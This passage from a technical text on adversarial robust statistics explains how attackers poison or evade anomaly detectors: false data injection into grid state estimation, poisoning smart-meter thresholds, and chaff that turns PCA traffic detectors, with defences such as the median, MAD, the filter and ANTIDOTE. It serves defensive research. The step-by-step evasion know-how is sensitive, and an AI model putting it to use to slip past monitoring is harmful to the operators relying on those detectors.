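The test reacts only to readings that contradict the physical model. Three readings can change in three independent directions, and two of these produce a contradiction. The third corresponds to a real change in the flow, which the operator must be able to measure. Random faults rarely change the readings in exactly this direction, but an attacker can do so deliberately. In general, a grid with N meters and D unknowns has D independent directions in which the test cannot detect a change. The attack corrupts the estimate directly, without any retraining, and does not poison H if the operator derives it from the layout of the grid.

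An attacker needs to know H and usually has to falsify several meters in a coordinated way, but neither requirement is a reliable defence. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes how an attacker can try to learn the system's parameters from measurements. According to *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016), the structure of H can also allow an attack to succeed with only a few meters. However, the exact cancellation above depends on the linear model, and *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) notes that much of the early research was limited to that model.

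The operator can respond by securing some meters so that nobody can falsify them. If the first meter in the example is secure, the attacker cannot add c to its reading, so he can no longer hide arbitrarily large errors. If he adds 3 and 6 to the other two readings, the squares now add up to 6.5 and raise the alarm. He can still hide a smaller error within the tolerance for noise, which lets him raise the estimate by up to about 1.1 megawatts if he knows all the readings.

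In a larger grid, the secure meters must determine every unknown by themselves, so the operator needs at least as many secure meters as there are unknowns. Securing that many may cost too much, so *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) considers how to protect only a chosen set of state variables at the lowest cost. The attacker can still falsify the other variables without changing the residual.

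## Robust estimates of centre and spread

Priors and fixed rules depend on what an expert knows. Robust estimators rely instead on the assumption that most of the data is honest.

### Influence and breakdown

Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to bad data in two ways. The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced, describes the effect of a tiny share of bad data at a single value. Let T(F) be the estimate when all the data follows the honest distribution F, and let Pₓ be a distribution with all its mass at x. Then

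IF(x) = lim [T((1 − η)F + ηPₓ) − T(F)] / η as η → 0

If the influence at x is 1.25, placing 1% of the data there moves the estimate by about 0.0125. For large shares of bad data, the relevant measure is the breakdown point, which is the smallest share that can push an estimate beyond any limit. An estimate of spread also breaks down if bad data can shrink it to zero.

The mean is not robust by either measure. A value's influence on it grows in proportion to the value's distance from the centre, and a single large enough value can move it anywhere. A trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the data from each end and averages the rest. A high outlier that is dropped still has some influence, because it takes the place of a high honest value that would otherwise have been dropped.

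Many robust estimators belong to a family called M-estimators, which find the centre T that solves

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0

for some function ψ. With ψ(r) = r, the solution is the mean. If ψ(r) is only the sign of r, the solution is the median, because equally many values must lie on either side. Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. It sets ψ(r) = r for deviations up to a limit b, and holds ψ at b or −b beyond that. The influence function of an M-estimator of the centre has the same shape as ψ, so a bounded ψ means bounded influence.

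For spread, the robust counterpart of the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

In a normal distribution, half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of the standard deviation.

The table compares these estimators on normal data with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how many clean observations each needs to match the precision of the mean or the standard deviation.

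| Estimator | Breakdown point | Largest influence | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | unlimited | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 10% | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Huber's estimator, b = 1.345 | 50% | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Median | 50% | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| Standard deviation | 0% | unlimited | 1 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 50% | 1.17 | 2.72 |

The 50% figure for Huber's estimator applies when the defender sets b with a robust estimate of spread, such as the MAD. If he uses the standard deviation instead, an attacker can inflate b and regain the influence that the limit was meant to remove.

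A detector with plenty of data loses little precision by using the median instead of the mean. If the 10,080 minutes in the traffic monitor's week were independent, the random error would be about 0.10 megabytes for the mean and about 0.12 for the median. Robust estimators have greater drawbacks when honest data is not normal.

### A threshold from nine values

Suppose a detector has nine clean training values, the whole numbers from 46 to 54. Their mean is 50 and their standard deviation is 2.74, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is 58.2. The median is also 50 and the MAD is 2, which gives a robust threshold of 50 + 3 × 1.4826 × 2, or 58.9. An attacker then adds two values, which make up 18% of the enlarged set.

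| Training values | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Nine clean values | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| With two more at 100 | 120.2 | 64.3 |
| With two more at 1,000 | 1,376 | 64.3 |
| With two more at 54 | 59.5 | 64.3 |

With two values at 100, the ordinary threshold rises above 100, so the detector would accept the attack values that raised it, an effect statisticians call masking. The robust threshold rises only to 64.3, because the median moves one place up the list, from 50 to 51, and the MAD grows from 2 to 3. Making the attack values larger would not raise the robust threshold further.

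The robust method does less well in the last row. Two values of 54, which is inside the honest range, raise the robust threshold as much as two values of 1,000 do. They also raise it more than they raise the ordinary threshold. The attacker can therefore get the full effect on the robust threshold without sending any unusual values.

The trimmed mean can shift if the defender underestimates how many values the attacker has poisoned. Dropping two values from each end of the poisoned list gives a centre of 51, the same as the median. Dropping only one from each end leaves a value of 100 in the average, which raises the centre to 56. Huber's estimator with b = 4 also gives 51.

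### How far a minority can move the median

For normal data, the worst case for the median has an exact formula. An attacker with a share ε does best by putting all his points above it. The median m, measured in standard deviations from the honest centre, then has to satisfy

(1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, so m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

where Φ(m) is the share of a normal distribution below m. The shift is 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 0.1 and 0.32 at 0.2. It grows quickly towards the breakdown point, to 0.97 at 0.4 and 2.06 at 0.49.

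More data does not reduce this error, and no other estimator can guarantee a smaller one. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why some error is unavoidable. If two normal distributions with slightly different means overlap enough, the attacker can add different bad points to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and the defender cannot tell which mean is the honest one. With 10% bad data, this works for means up to 0.28 standard deviations apart. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of the two cases, which is exactly the median's worst error.

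The robust estimates also limit how far an attacker who raises traffic in one minute out of ten can widen the outbound traffic monitor's learned radius. Suppose the monitor uses the median and 4 × 1.4826 × MAD in place of the mean and four standard deviations, and traffic in honest minutes is normally distributed with a mean of 100 megabytes and a standard deviation of 10. The attacker can then move the centre to 101.4 and the radius to 45.8, so the top of the range is about 147 megabytes. It stays there in later weeks because the limit depends on the share of minutes he raises, not on the values he sends. To get the 180-megabyte theft accepted, he would need to raise about 30% of the minutes.

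These figures are for an attacker who raises minutes at random. An attacker who can see the current traffic can choose which minutes to raise. Diakonikolas and Kane's "strong contamination model" covers this case, since its adversary inspects the data, removes a share ε of it and substitutes his own points. At ε = 0.1, he can move the median by 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.14. On the monitor, he does best by raising minutes that would have fallen just below the centre, which lifts the top of the range to about 154 megabytes. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) analyses Huber's estimator and similar ones against such an attacker, who knows the uncorrupted points and can replace any minority of them.

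Using the median to estimate the mean also requires the honest data to be roughly symmetric. For skewed data, Diakonikolas and Kane use the trimmed mean, whose worst-case error depends on how heavy the tails are. If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, this error is of order σε√log(1/ε), where σ is the standard deviation. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ², the error is of order σ√ε, because the attacker can then imitate or remove rare, distant honest values that affect the mean. At ε = 0.05, √ε is about 0.22, more than four times ε.

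### Where the median and MAD fail

The protection ends when the attacker supplies half the data. In the example with nine clean values, eight attack values at 100 raise the robust threshold to 89.6, and larger ones would not raise it further. A ninth raises it to 179.3, and the threshold then grows with the size of the attack values. This limit applies separately to each set of data that the detector fits, so a monitor with a separate model for a quiet hour of the night could fail as F-Secure's median did on rare pairs of programs.

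A MAD of zero is a problem even without an attacker. Suppose a server has no failed logins in 60% of minutes. The median number of failures and the MAD are both 0, so the threshold is 0 and the detector raises an alarm in the other 40% of minutes, 576 times a day. An attacker can also force the MAD to zero. If 40% of honest connections have exactly the same size, an attacker who supplies just over a sixth of all connections at that size makes it the size of more than half of them. The MAD is then zero, and every connection of a different size raises an alarm. The breakdown point of 50% in the table does not apply here, because it assumes data without repeated values. An expert can prevent the problem by setting a minimum spread.

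A detector that uses robust estimates can also flag rare honest behaviour as an attack. Suppose the monitored server sends its backup for two hours every night at 300 megabytes a minute. These minutes make up 8% of the data. With the mean and four standard deviations, the top of the range is about 341 megabytes, so the backup passes, but so would a theft of 200 megabytes a minute at any time of day. With the median and MAD, the top is about 146 megabytes, and the backup raises 120 alarms a day. Retraining never fixes this, because the backup remains a minority of the data. The administrator could fit a separate model for the backup hours, but would need to know about the backup.

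Robust estimators are weaker still against an attacker who changes many values slightly. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, let him see all N points and change every one, provided that the changes Δxᵢ are small on average:

(1/N) Σ |Δxᵢ|^p ≤ η^p

The adversarial influence function is the largest change an attacker can cause in an estimate, divided by η, the limit on the size of his changes to the data, as η becomes very small. For estimates of the centre, the lowest possible value is 1, which the mean achieves. When p = 2, which limits the average squared change, the value for Huber's estimator is √(1/β), where β is the share of points within its limit b. This is about 1.10 for b = 1.345 on normal data. The value for the trimmed mean that drops 10% from each end is 1.12.

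The mean does best here because it gives every point equal weight, so the attacker gains nothing by concentrating his changes. Huber's estimator does not respond to small changes in the points beyond b, so the attacker can use his whole budget on the others. The median is an extreme case, since it depends only on the values in the middle. On the traffic monitor, an attacker can add traffic to every minute that has between 100 and 104.2 megabytes, bringing each up to 104.2. This affects about 16% of minutes, and the root-mean-square change over the week is 1 megabyte. The median rises by 4.2 megabytes, while the same budget could raise the mean by at most 1.

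The best estimator therefore depends on what limits the attacker. The median is much safer against a few insertions of any size, but the mean is safer if the attacker can make small changes to every value. Lai and Bayraktar also derived the estimator that is least sensitive to small changes for a given cap on the influence of outliers. Like Huber's, it gives distant points a constant influence, but its response levels off gradually towards the tails instead of abruptly at b.

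Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, found the same trade-off when a defender estimates centre and spread together, as a detector with a learned threshold does. They measured sensitivity by the combined error in both estimates. For p = 2, the mean and standard deviation together have a sensitivity of √2, which is not the lowest possible. They also derived the optimal pair of estimators for a given cap on the influence of outliers. Their results describe the worst small change to a data set but do not show how a real detector performs.

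### Learning alarm thresholds for smart meters

In *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022) tested robust thresholds on real consumption data from 200 household electricity meters. They trained the detector on readings from 2014 and 2015, tuned it on the first three months of 2016 and tested it on the rest of that year.

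The detector looks for customers or intruders who falsify readings. Each day, it transforms the consumption data from the meters and divides their harmonic mean by their arithmetic mean. This ratio is fairly stable when the readings are genuine. The detector compares it with the usual range for that time of year and records how far it falls outside. It adds up these deviations over a sliding window of days and raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold. It sets each threshold to the constant that best fits the totals from the training years.

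An attacker who makes these totals larger during training widens the thresholds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector. He controls 20% to 70% of the meters and falsifies their readings by an average of 50 to 300 watts from April to June 2014. Lowering the readings moved the ratio in only one direction but widened both thresholds. The poisoned months reduced the expected ratio for that time of year, so the honest ratios from the other year looked too high and raised the upper threshold too.

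In the second attack, an insider changes the stored totals just before the detector learns from them. He calculates which totals have the most effect on the training error and changes those first. He changes between four and 40 totals, depending on the test.

The original detector minimised the absolute error, with different weights for totals above and below the threshold. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this with squared error, Huber's loss and the Cauchy loss:

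β² log(1 + (s/β)²)

where s is the distance between a total and the threshold, and β sets the scale. The pull of a total on the threshold is proportional to s/(1 + (s/β)²). It rises until s = β and then falls towards zero, much like the pull of an outlier under the Student's t distribution. Under Huber's loss, by contrast, the pull of a distant total stays constant.

They measured protection by the revenue lost to falsified readings that the detector missed. For example, if 120 meters each under-report by 100 watts, their formula gives a loss of $34.56 a day, or about $3,110 over 90 days. In every comparison they reported, revenue losses with the unweighted Cauchy loss function were no higher than with any alternative. The table shows the trade-off in false alarms, measured as the expected number of days between them.

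| Loss | No poisoning | Falsified meters | Falsified totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, weighted | 364 | 365 | 364 |
| Absolute error, weighted | 364 | 334 | 337 |
| Huber, weighted | 364 | 314 | 310 |
| Huber, unweighted | 45.5 | 253 | 257 |
| Cauchy, weighted | 45.5 | 115 | 248 |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 45.5 | 104 | 244 |

A year with only one false alarm counts as a gap of 364 days between alarms, so small differences near that value mean little. On clean data, the Cauchy loss produced a false alarm about every six and a half weeks, eight times as often as the original detector. An electricity company could probably still cope with that rate. Under poisoning, the gap between false alarms widened to 104 days or more, which suggests that the attacks still loosened the Cauchy thresholds somewhat.

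Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that poisoning is not very likely, so a company has to weigh protection from poisoning against the false alarms that come in every ordinary year. They tuned the detector with false alarms weighted more than twice as heavily as missed attacks and chose its settings by random search, so different choices could change the balance. Because the Cauchy loss also reduces the influence of honest totals that are far from the rest, its thresholds are tighter on clean data.

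### Small errors in many features

Most detectors track many features, which lets an attacker do serious damage with points that look ordinary in each one. For example, an attacker might control 5% of the data for a detector with 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If he sets every feature of his points to 1, no single value is suspicious, because about a third of honest values lie at least this far from the centre. His points are not unusually far away overall, either, since their distance from the centre is √1000, or 31.6, which is also the typical distance of an honest point.

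But honest points scatter in all directions, while the attacker's points all lie in the same direction. The attacker's points move the mean by 0.05 in every feature, for a total shift of 0.05 × √1000, or 1.58. Taking the median of each feature separately gives a larger total shift, 2.09, even though each median moves by only 0.066, which is within the limit given by the formula for one feature. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error that grows with √d, where d is the number of features.

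How much a shift of 1.58 matters depends on the detector. A detector that accepts everything within a hypersphere needs a radius of at least 31.6 to admit typical honest points, so the shift is at most 5% of the radius. But some detectors, such as those based on principal components, judge traffic along particular combinations of features. Honest data here has a standard deviation of only 1 along any such direction, so the same shift is large.

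A better median, the Tukey median, has been known since the 1970s. It is a point that lies near the middle of the data in every direction. For normal data, its worst error is proportional to ε and does not grow with the number of features. But finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, and Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method whose running time grows with 2^d, which is too slow for 1,000 features.

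### Filtering along the worst direction

In 2016, two groups independently found practical ways around this obstacle. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presents one of these methods, called the filter. It only has to find the bad points that pull the mean in the same direction, because those that scatter in random directions largely cancel out and do little harm.

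Suppose a share ε of bad points moves the mean by δ in some direction. On average, these points must lie about δ/ε from the honest centre in that direction. They therefore add about

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. In the example with 1,000 features, δ = 1.58 and ε = 0.05, so the bad points add about 50 to a variance that should be 1. The defender does not know the direction in advance, but he can calculate the direction in which the data varies most, which is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The filter then works as follows:

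1. Calculate the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data would produce, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre in that direction. Find a distance that many more points exceed than honest data would allow, and remove those points.
5. Return to step 1.

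In the example, the first pass finds the direction in which all features rise together. Along it, almost all honest points lie within three or four standard deviations of the centre, while the attacker's points lie 31.6 away, so the filter removes them in one step. If the attacker spreads his points over several directions or places them closer to the centre, the filter needs more passes. It also removes some honest points, but provably removes more of the attacker's points than honest ones.

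An attacker who wants to survive the filter has to keep his points within the range of honest values in every direction. If he places 5% of the data two standard deviations out in one direction, the mean moves by 0.1, but the variance there only rises from 1 to about 1.14. This accounts for the form of the guarantee. For honest data with a known covariance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the filter's error is at most a constant times

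ε√log(1/ε)

however many features there are. At ε = 0.05 this expression is 0.087, compared with the shift of 1.58 in the plain mean. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions.

### What the filter needs

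The first guarantee requires a lot of data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, proved that about d/ε² points are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features and ε = 0.05, that is 400,000 points, or 40 weeks of one-minute records. With less data, some directions have suspiciously high variance by chance. In a clean week of 10,080 independent minutes with 1,000 features, the largest variance in any direction is about 1.7 instead of 1, so the filter has to tolerate that much. This tolerance could let an attacker hide a shift of roughly √(0.05 × 0.7), or 0.19, which is still far less than 1.58 and less than the random error of 0.31 in the mean of a clean week.

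The covariance is harder to obtain. Real traffic features are correlated, so a defender needs their covariance to rescale them so that honest data varies equally in every direction, and he usually has to estimate it from the same poisoned data. Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the filter to estimate covariance by looking for combinations of two features at a time that vary too much. For normally distributed data, the number of points needed rises to about d²/ε². With 1,000 features this is 400 million, or more than 700 years of one-minute records, so a defender would have to use far fewer features or record each connection separately.

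The proofs also assume that honest points are independent draws from a single distribution and that the defender knows an upper limit on ε. Network traffic violates the first assumption because it follows daily and weekly cycles, and neighbouring minutes resemble each other. A direction with high variance may reflect only the difference between day and night. If the filter removes the smaller of these two groups, the detector will raise alarms on that traffic, as the median-based monitor did on the nightly backup.

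Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the original filter, implemented directly, often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious. They adjusted the thresholds until the filter discarded between half and one and a half times the expected share of bad points, and they measured distances from the median instead of the mean. On artificial, normally distributed data with 100 to 400 features and 10% bad points, the adjusted filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the honest points alone. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and a method that removes individual outliers grew with the number of features. The tests used up to 400,000 points, and the experimenters drew the bad points from fixed distributions, so they did not test the filter against an attacker who adapted to the adjusted thresholds.

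The filter was also tested on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 features. In the original data, the two main directions of variation produce a rough map of Europe. Added noise destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers. In a security detector, a filter might similarly remove legitimate data from a small office or a rarely used program.

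Later research improved the guarantees and applied the approach more widely, including to the gradients used to train models. *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022) uses another spectral method, which reduces the number of dimensions step by step, and comes close to the smallest possible worst-case error. Other researchers have studied what a defender can do when most of the data is bad. Lai and Bayraktar report that an algorithm can return a short list of estimates, at least one of which is accurate, or use a small trusted data set to extract information from a much larger untrusted one. A defender with some trusted data could therefore still learn something after an attacker has corrupted more than half of the data, when the median and MAD offer no protection.

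## Robust principal component analysis of network traffic

Some detectors learn which features normally rise and fall together, and raise an alarm when an event breaks the pattern. Nelson and his colleagues poisoned one that monitors an Internet backbone, then rebuilt it with robust estimators to see how much damage this could prevent.

### Surges hidden in link totals

A backbone network connects the places, called nodes, where traffic enters and leaves it. All the traffic from one node to another forms a flow, and each link carries many flows. Operators routinely record the total traffic on each link, but measuring each flow takes a lot of resources. They therefore have to use link totals to detect a surge in one flow, such as one caused by a denial-of-service attack that floods a victim with traffic. Much larger flows on the same link can hide the surge.

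Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Let x list the totals on all links in one ten-minute interval, and let c be the average of x over a week. The first principal component, v₁, is the direction w of length 1 that maximises the variance of w · x. The second is the direction perpendicular to v₁ with the largest remaining variance, and so on. Because traffic on most links follows the same daily cycle, three or four components accounted for the vast majority of the variance in data from two networks with more than 40 links each.

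The detector treats the first K components as normal variation. For each new interval, it calculates the squared residual, which measures the deviation that these components do not explain:

‖r‖² = ‖x − c‖² − Σ (vₖ · (x − c))², summed over k = 1 to K

A surge in one flow adds the same amount of traffic to every link on its route. The daily cycle does not produce that pattern, so the surge usually leaves a large residual. The detector raises an alarm when the squared residual exceeds a threshold called the Q-statistic. The formula for this threshold uses the variances of the remaining components to estimate the value that only a chosen share of normal intervals, such as 0.1%, would exceed. It assumes the data is normally distributed.

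Lakhina and colleagues tested the detector on three weeks of data. It found 21 of the 26 largest anomalies that a separate analysis of individual flows had identified, and raised 11 false alarms in 2,998 normal intervals.

They also worked out when the detector must notice a surge. Let u be the length of the part of the surge's direction that lies outside the normal components, from 0 to 1, and let δ be the square root of the threshold. A surge of size f is certain to raise an alarm if

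f > 2δ/u

The normal components follow the directions of greatest variance, so u tends to be small for flows that vary a lot. An attacker can therefore prepare for a flood by making the flow that will carry it vary more during the training week.

### Turning the main direction

Suppose a detector has two features and treats one principal component as normal. Unpoisoned points have a variance of 9 along the first axis, which represents the daily cycle, and 1 along the second, which represents the flow that the attacker wants to flood. The first principal component therefore lies along the first axis, and the residual is the second coordinate. A flood of size 10 has a squared residual of 100, which exceeds the threshold of about 11.

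The attacker then supplies 10% of the training points, half at +10 and half at −10 on the second axis. The variances become

first axis: 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

second axis: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

The main direction flips to the second axis, so the detector now treats variation in the attacker's flow as normal, and a flood of any size along that axis leaves no residual. Monitoring the mean would not reveal the attack, because the poison points balance each other and keep it at zero.

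With points at ±L, the attacker must control more than 8/(8 + L²) of the data to flip the direction. This share is 7.4% at L = 10, 2.0% at L = 20 and less than 0.1% at L = 100. PCA therefore has a breakdown point of zero, like the variance it maximises.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that treating more components as normal did not protect the detector. A larger set of normal components is also more likely to include the direction in which the attacker adds variance.

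### What the attacker knows

On a real network the attacker can only add traffic. Nelson assumed that the attacker controls computers or a router at one node and wants to flood a victim through the backbone. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's data, so the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow in the week before the flood. Nelson compared three attackers who differ in what they know.

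An attacker who knows nothing about current traffic flips a coin in each interval and adds either a fixed amount or nothing.

An attacker who can see the total x on the link where his traffic enters adds chaff only when that total is already high:

a = (max(0, x − α))^θ

Here α is usually the average traffic and θ controls the strength of the attack. This works better because the chaff amplifies variation that already exists:

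Var(x + a) = Var(x) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(x, a)

For example, let honest traffic on the link be normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a variance of 100. A coin-flipping attacker who adds 0 or 20 raises the mean by 10 and the variance to 200. An attacker who uses the formula with θ = 1.38 also raises the mean by about 10, but raises the variance to about 670.

The strongest attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but the case indicates how much damage chaff can cause. Finding the best chaff exactly is too hard, so Nelson solved a simplified problem that maximises the variation along the target flow for a given total amount of chaff. In the solution, the attacker adds chaff only to the links that the target flow uses, and gains nothing by poisoning a larger flow that dominates the principal components.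 An attacker at a single node can therefore poison the right links, and lacks only the best timing. The simplified problem assumes that traffic varies equally in each of its main directions, but real traffic does not.

### Directions of greatest MAD

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed the repaired detector, ANTIDOTE. It modifies PCA to choose main directions that maximise the MAD instead of the variance, and it centres the data on the geometric median instead of the mean.

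For ordinary PCA, standard matrix calculations give the components exactly. No such shortcut exists for the MAD, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, a search procedure by Croux and colleagues:

1. Start with a candidate direction w.
2. Take one of the original axes, e, and try a grid of angles φ, each of which gives the direction cos(φ)·w + sin(φ)·e. Keep the direction with the largest MAD.
3. Repeat this for every axis, then go through the axes again with a narrower range of angles.
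4. Remove the variation along the chosen direction from the data, and start again for the next component.

In the example with two features, the poison lies at 0 on the first axis and at ±10 on the second. The MAD is 1.77 along the first axis and 0.76 along the second, compared with 2.02 and 0.67 on clean data. The MAD is therefore still clearly larger along the first axis, whereas the poison made the variance larger along the second.

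The search also covers directions between the axes, where the attacker gains a little. The largest MAD, 2.24, lies about 13 degrees from the first axis. At that angle, the poison is just far enough out to count among the larger deviations, while the unpoisoned points still vary almost as much as they do along the first axis. A flood along the second axis keeps 97% of its size in the residual, so the detector can still catch it. Nelson observed a similar effect on real traffic, where heavy poisoning turned the first ordinary component far towards the target flow but the robust one only slightly.

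### A threshold for robust residuals

Changing only the direction is not enough, because the poison then ends up in the residual and inflates the old threshold, the Q-statistic. In the example, the residual variance rises from 1 to about 10.8, and the threshold from about 11 to about 120. A flood of size 10 leaves a squared residual of 95, so it goes undetected even though the main direction has barely moved.

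Nelson found that the Q-statistic also failed in the opposite way. On real traffic, it greatly underestimated the spread of the residuals that PCA-GRID left, so it would have raised alarms on too much normal traffic. Ordinary PCA chooses its components to minimize the sum of squared residuals, which tends to draw unusual intervals into the model. PCA-GRID leaves those intervals in the residuals, which then have many more large values than a normal distribution would.

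ANTIDOTE therefore fits a Laplace distribution to the squared residuals. This distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. The median sets its centre and the MAD sets its width. For a false alarm rate of β, the threshold is

median + MAD × ln(1/(2β)) / ln 2

At β = 0.1%, this is the median plus 8.97 times the MAD. In the poisoned example, the threshold is about 8, so the flood of size 10 raises an alarm.

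The false alarm rate of 0.1% is accurate only if squared residuals follow a Laplace distribution. In the clean example they are squares of normally distributed values, and 4% of honest points exceed the threshold. With 50 independent residual features of equal variance, far fewer than 0.1% would exceed it. An operator should therefore measure the false alarm rate on real traffic rather than rely on the formula.

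### One week of poison on Abilene

Nelson tested both detectors on traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes and therefore 144 flows, counting traffic that enters and leaves at the same node. The detectors' input was the total traffic on each of 54 links, including the connections into and out of each node, in five-minute intervals. Both were trained on one week of August 2004 and tested on the next. Nelson simulated a flood in every flow in each of the test week's 2,016 intervals, about 290,000 floods in all. Each flood set the flow to 1.5 times the level that Lakhina and colleagues had used to mark an important anomaly on this network.

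Some flows were easy to attack without any poisoning. The ordinary detector could barely detect surges between Chicago and Los Angeles, because its normal components already pointed in that direction. PCA-GRID did not have this weakness. Both detectors were somewhat weak on traffic that entered and left the network at Washington.

Without poison, the ordinary detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the attacked links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods from the attacker who could see one link and 38% from the attacker who knew the whole network. With 30% more traffic, it missed over 90% of floods from the attacker who knew the whole network, although so much extra traffic might itself attract attention. The 2008 study by Rubinstein and colleagues reported a slightly smaller effect for the one-link attacker, an increase from 4% to 24%.

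Changing the alarm threshold could not fix the ordinary detector. With 20% more traffic on the attacked links, its average AUC for ranking floods above normal intervals was already close to 50%, the AUC of random guessing.

For a given amount of chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the ordinary detector. This suggests that a one-link attacker who added 10% more traffic would evade it around 14% of the time, still almost four times the ordinary detector's miss rate on clean data. ANTIDOTE's AUC fell much more slowly than the ordinary detector's and was higher once chaff reached 5%. When Nelson poisoned each of the 144 flows in turn, ANTIDOTE did better on most of them. Both detectors were close to perfect on the few flows where the ordinary one did better.

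On clean data, ANTIDOTE had a slightly lower AUC, a difference that Nelson considered insignificant. This loss is much smaller than those of the robust methods at F-Secure or the Cauchy thresholds for electricity meters. However, the AUC comparison comes from one pair of weeks, which Nelson chose because the ordinary detector missed the fewest floods in them. The false alarm rates are also estimates, because nobody had labelled the anomalies in the recorded traffic. Nelson counted an interval as normal only if the flow was close to a smoothed forecast, which leaves out the unusual but legitimate traffic most likely to cause false alarms.

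The attacks also ranked differently against ANTIDOTE. The attacker who knew the whole network did the least damage, because his chaff was designed for a detector that measures variance. The coin-flipping attacker remained as effective as before. He shifts about half of all intervals by the same amount, which splits the data into two groups, and no method based on main directions can easily identify the unpoisoned group.

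The directions PCA-GRID finds inherit the MAD's breakdown point of 50%, but that figure assumes that the attacker corrupts only a minority of the points. On a network, each point is a set of totals for one interval, and both attackers at a single node alter roughly half of the points. They follow the alteration model that Huang and colleagues described, not the insertion model. The breakdown point therefore guarantees little here, and the case for ANTIDOTE rests on the experiments.

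### Poison that grows every week

Before retraining, the detector discards intervals that raised an alarm, so a patient attacker can start with little chaff and send more each week, as in the frog-boiling attacks on other systems.

Nelson could not test this on the recorded traffic, which changed so much over the six months that the ordinary detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attack. Instead, he simulated traffic with the daily and weekly cycles of each Abilene flow but no long-term change. The attacker could see one link and raised average traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week.

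| Weekly growth | Ordinary PCA | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | misses over 50% of floods after 10 weeks | misses under 20% after 10 weeks |
| 5% | misses 50% after 3 weeks | peaks after a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | misses over 70% after 3 weeks | peaks after a few weeks, then falls |

An attacker who increases traffic by 5% a week has raised it by about 16% after three weeks. Reaching the same miss rate in a single week takes an increase of about 18%. The slower attack therefore saves little traffic, but no single week shows a large increase. The ordinary detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff on the slower schedules. On the fastest schedule, it rejected much more at first, but after a month it had learned to accept most of the chaff.

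On the faster schedules, by contrast, ANTIDOTE rejected more of the chaff as it grew, so the later models contained less poison and recovered. When the chaff grew by 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE rejected only about 9% of it, and the miss rate kept rising slowly, although it seemed to level off eventually. An attacker with months to prepare would therefore do better with slow growth.

The simulation made the task easier for both detectors because legitimate traffic patterns never changed. The ordinary detector failed even under these ideal conditions, so the simulation is a fair demonstration of its vulnerability. It is weaker evidence for ANTIDOTE, which on a real network would also have to distinguish slow poisoning from slow growth in legitimate traffic.

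### Tuning problems without an attacker

PCA detectors can be unreliable even when nobody is poisoning them. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues examined a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network. Their detector tracked how evenly traffic was spread over addresses and ports, and they checked its alarms by hand.

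The results depended heavily on K, the number of components treated as normal. When the detector grouped Geant's traffic by entry router, the share of alarms that were false varied between 3.1% and 15.8% for K from 2 to 6. When it grouped traffic by incoming link, increasing K from 6 to 8 raised the share from 9.2% to 31.6%. The best K also differed between networks and traffic groupings.

None of the rules they tried for choosing K was reliable. Lakhina and colleagues' rule was to go through the components in order and stop at the first one along which some interval lay more than three standard deviations from the mean. For Geant's routers, this rule gave two components, which led to about three times as many false alarms as the best K. For Abilene's routers it gave none, which leaves the detector without a model of normal traffic.

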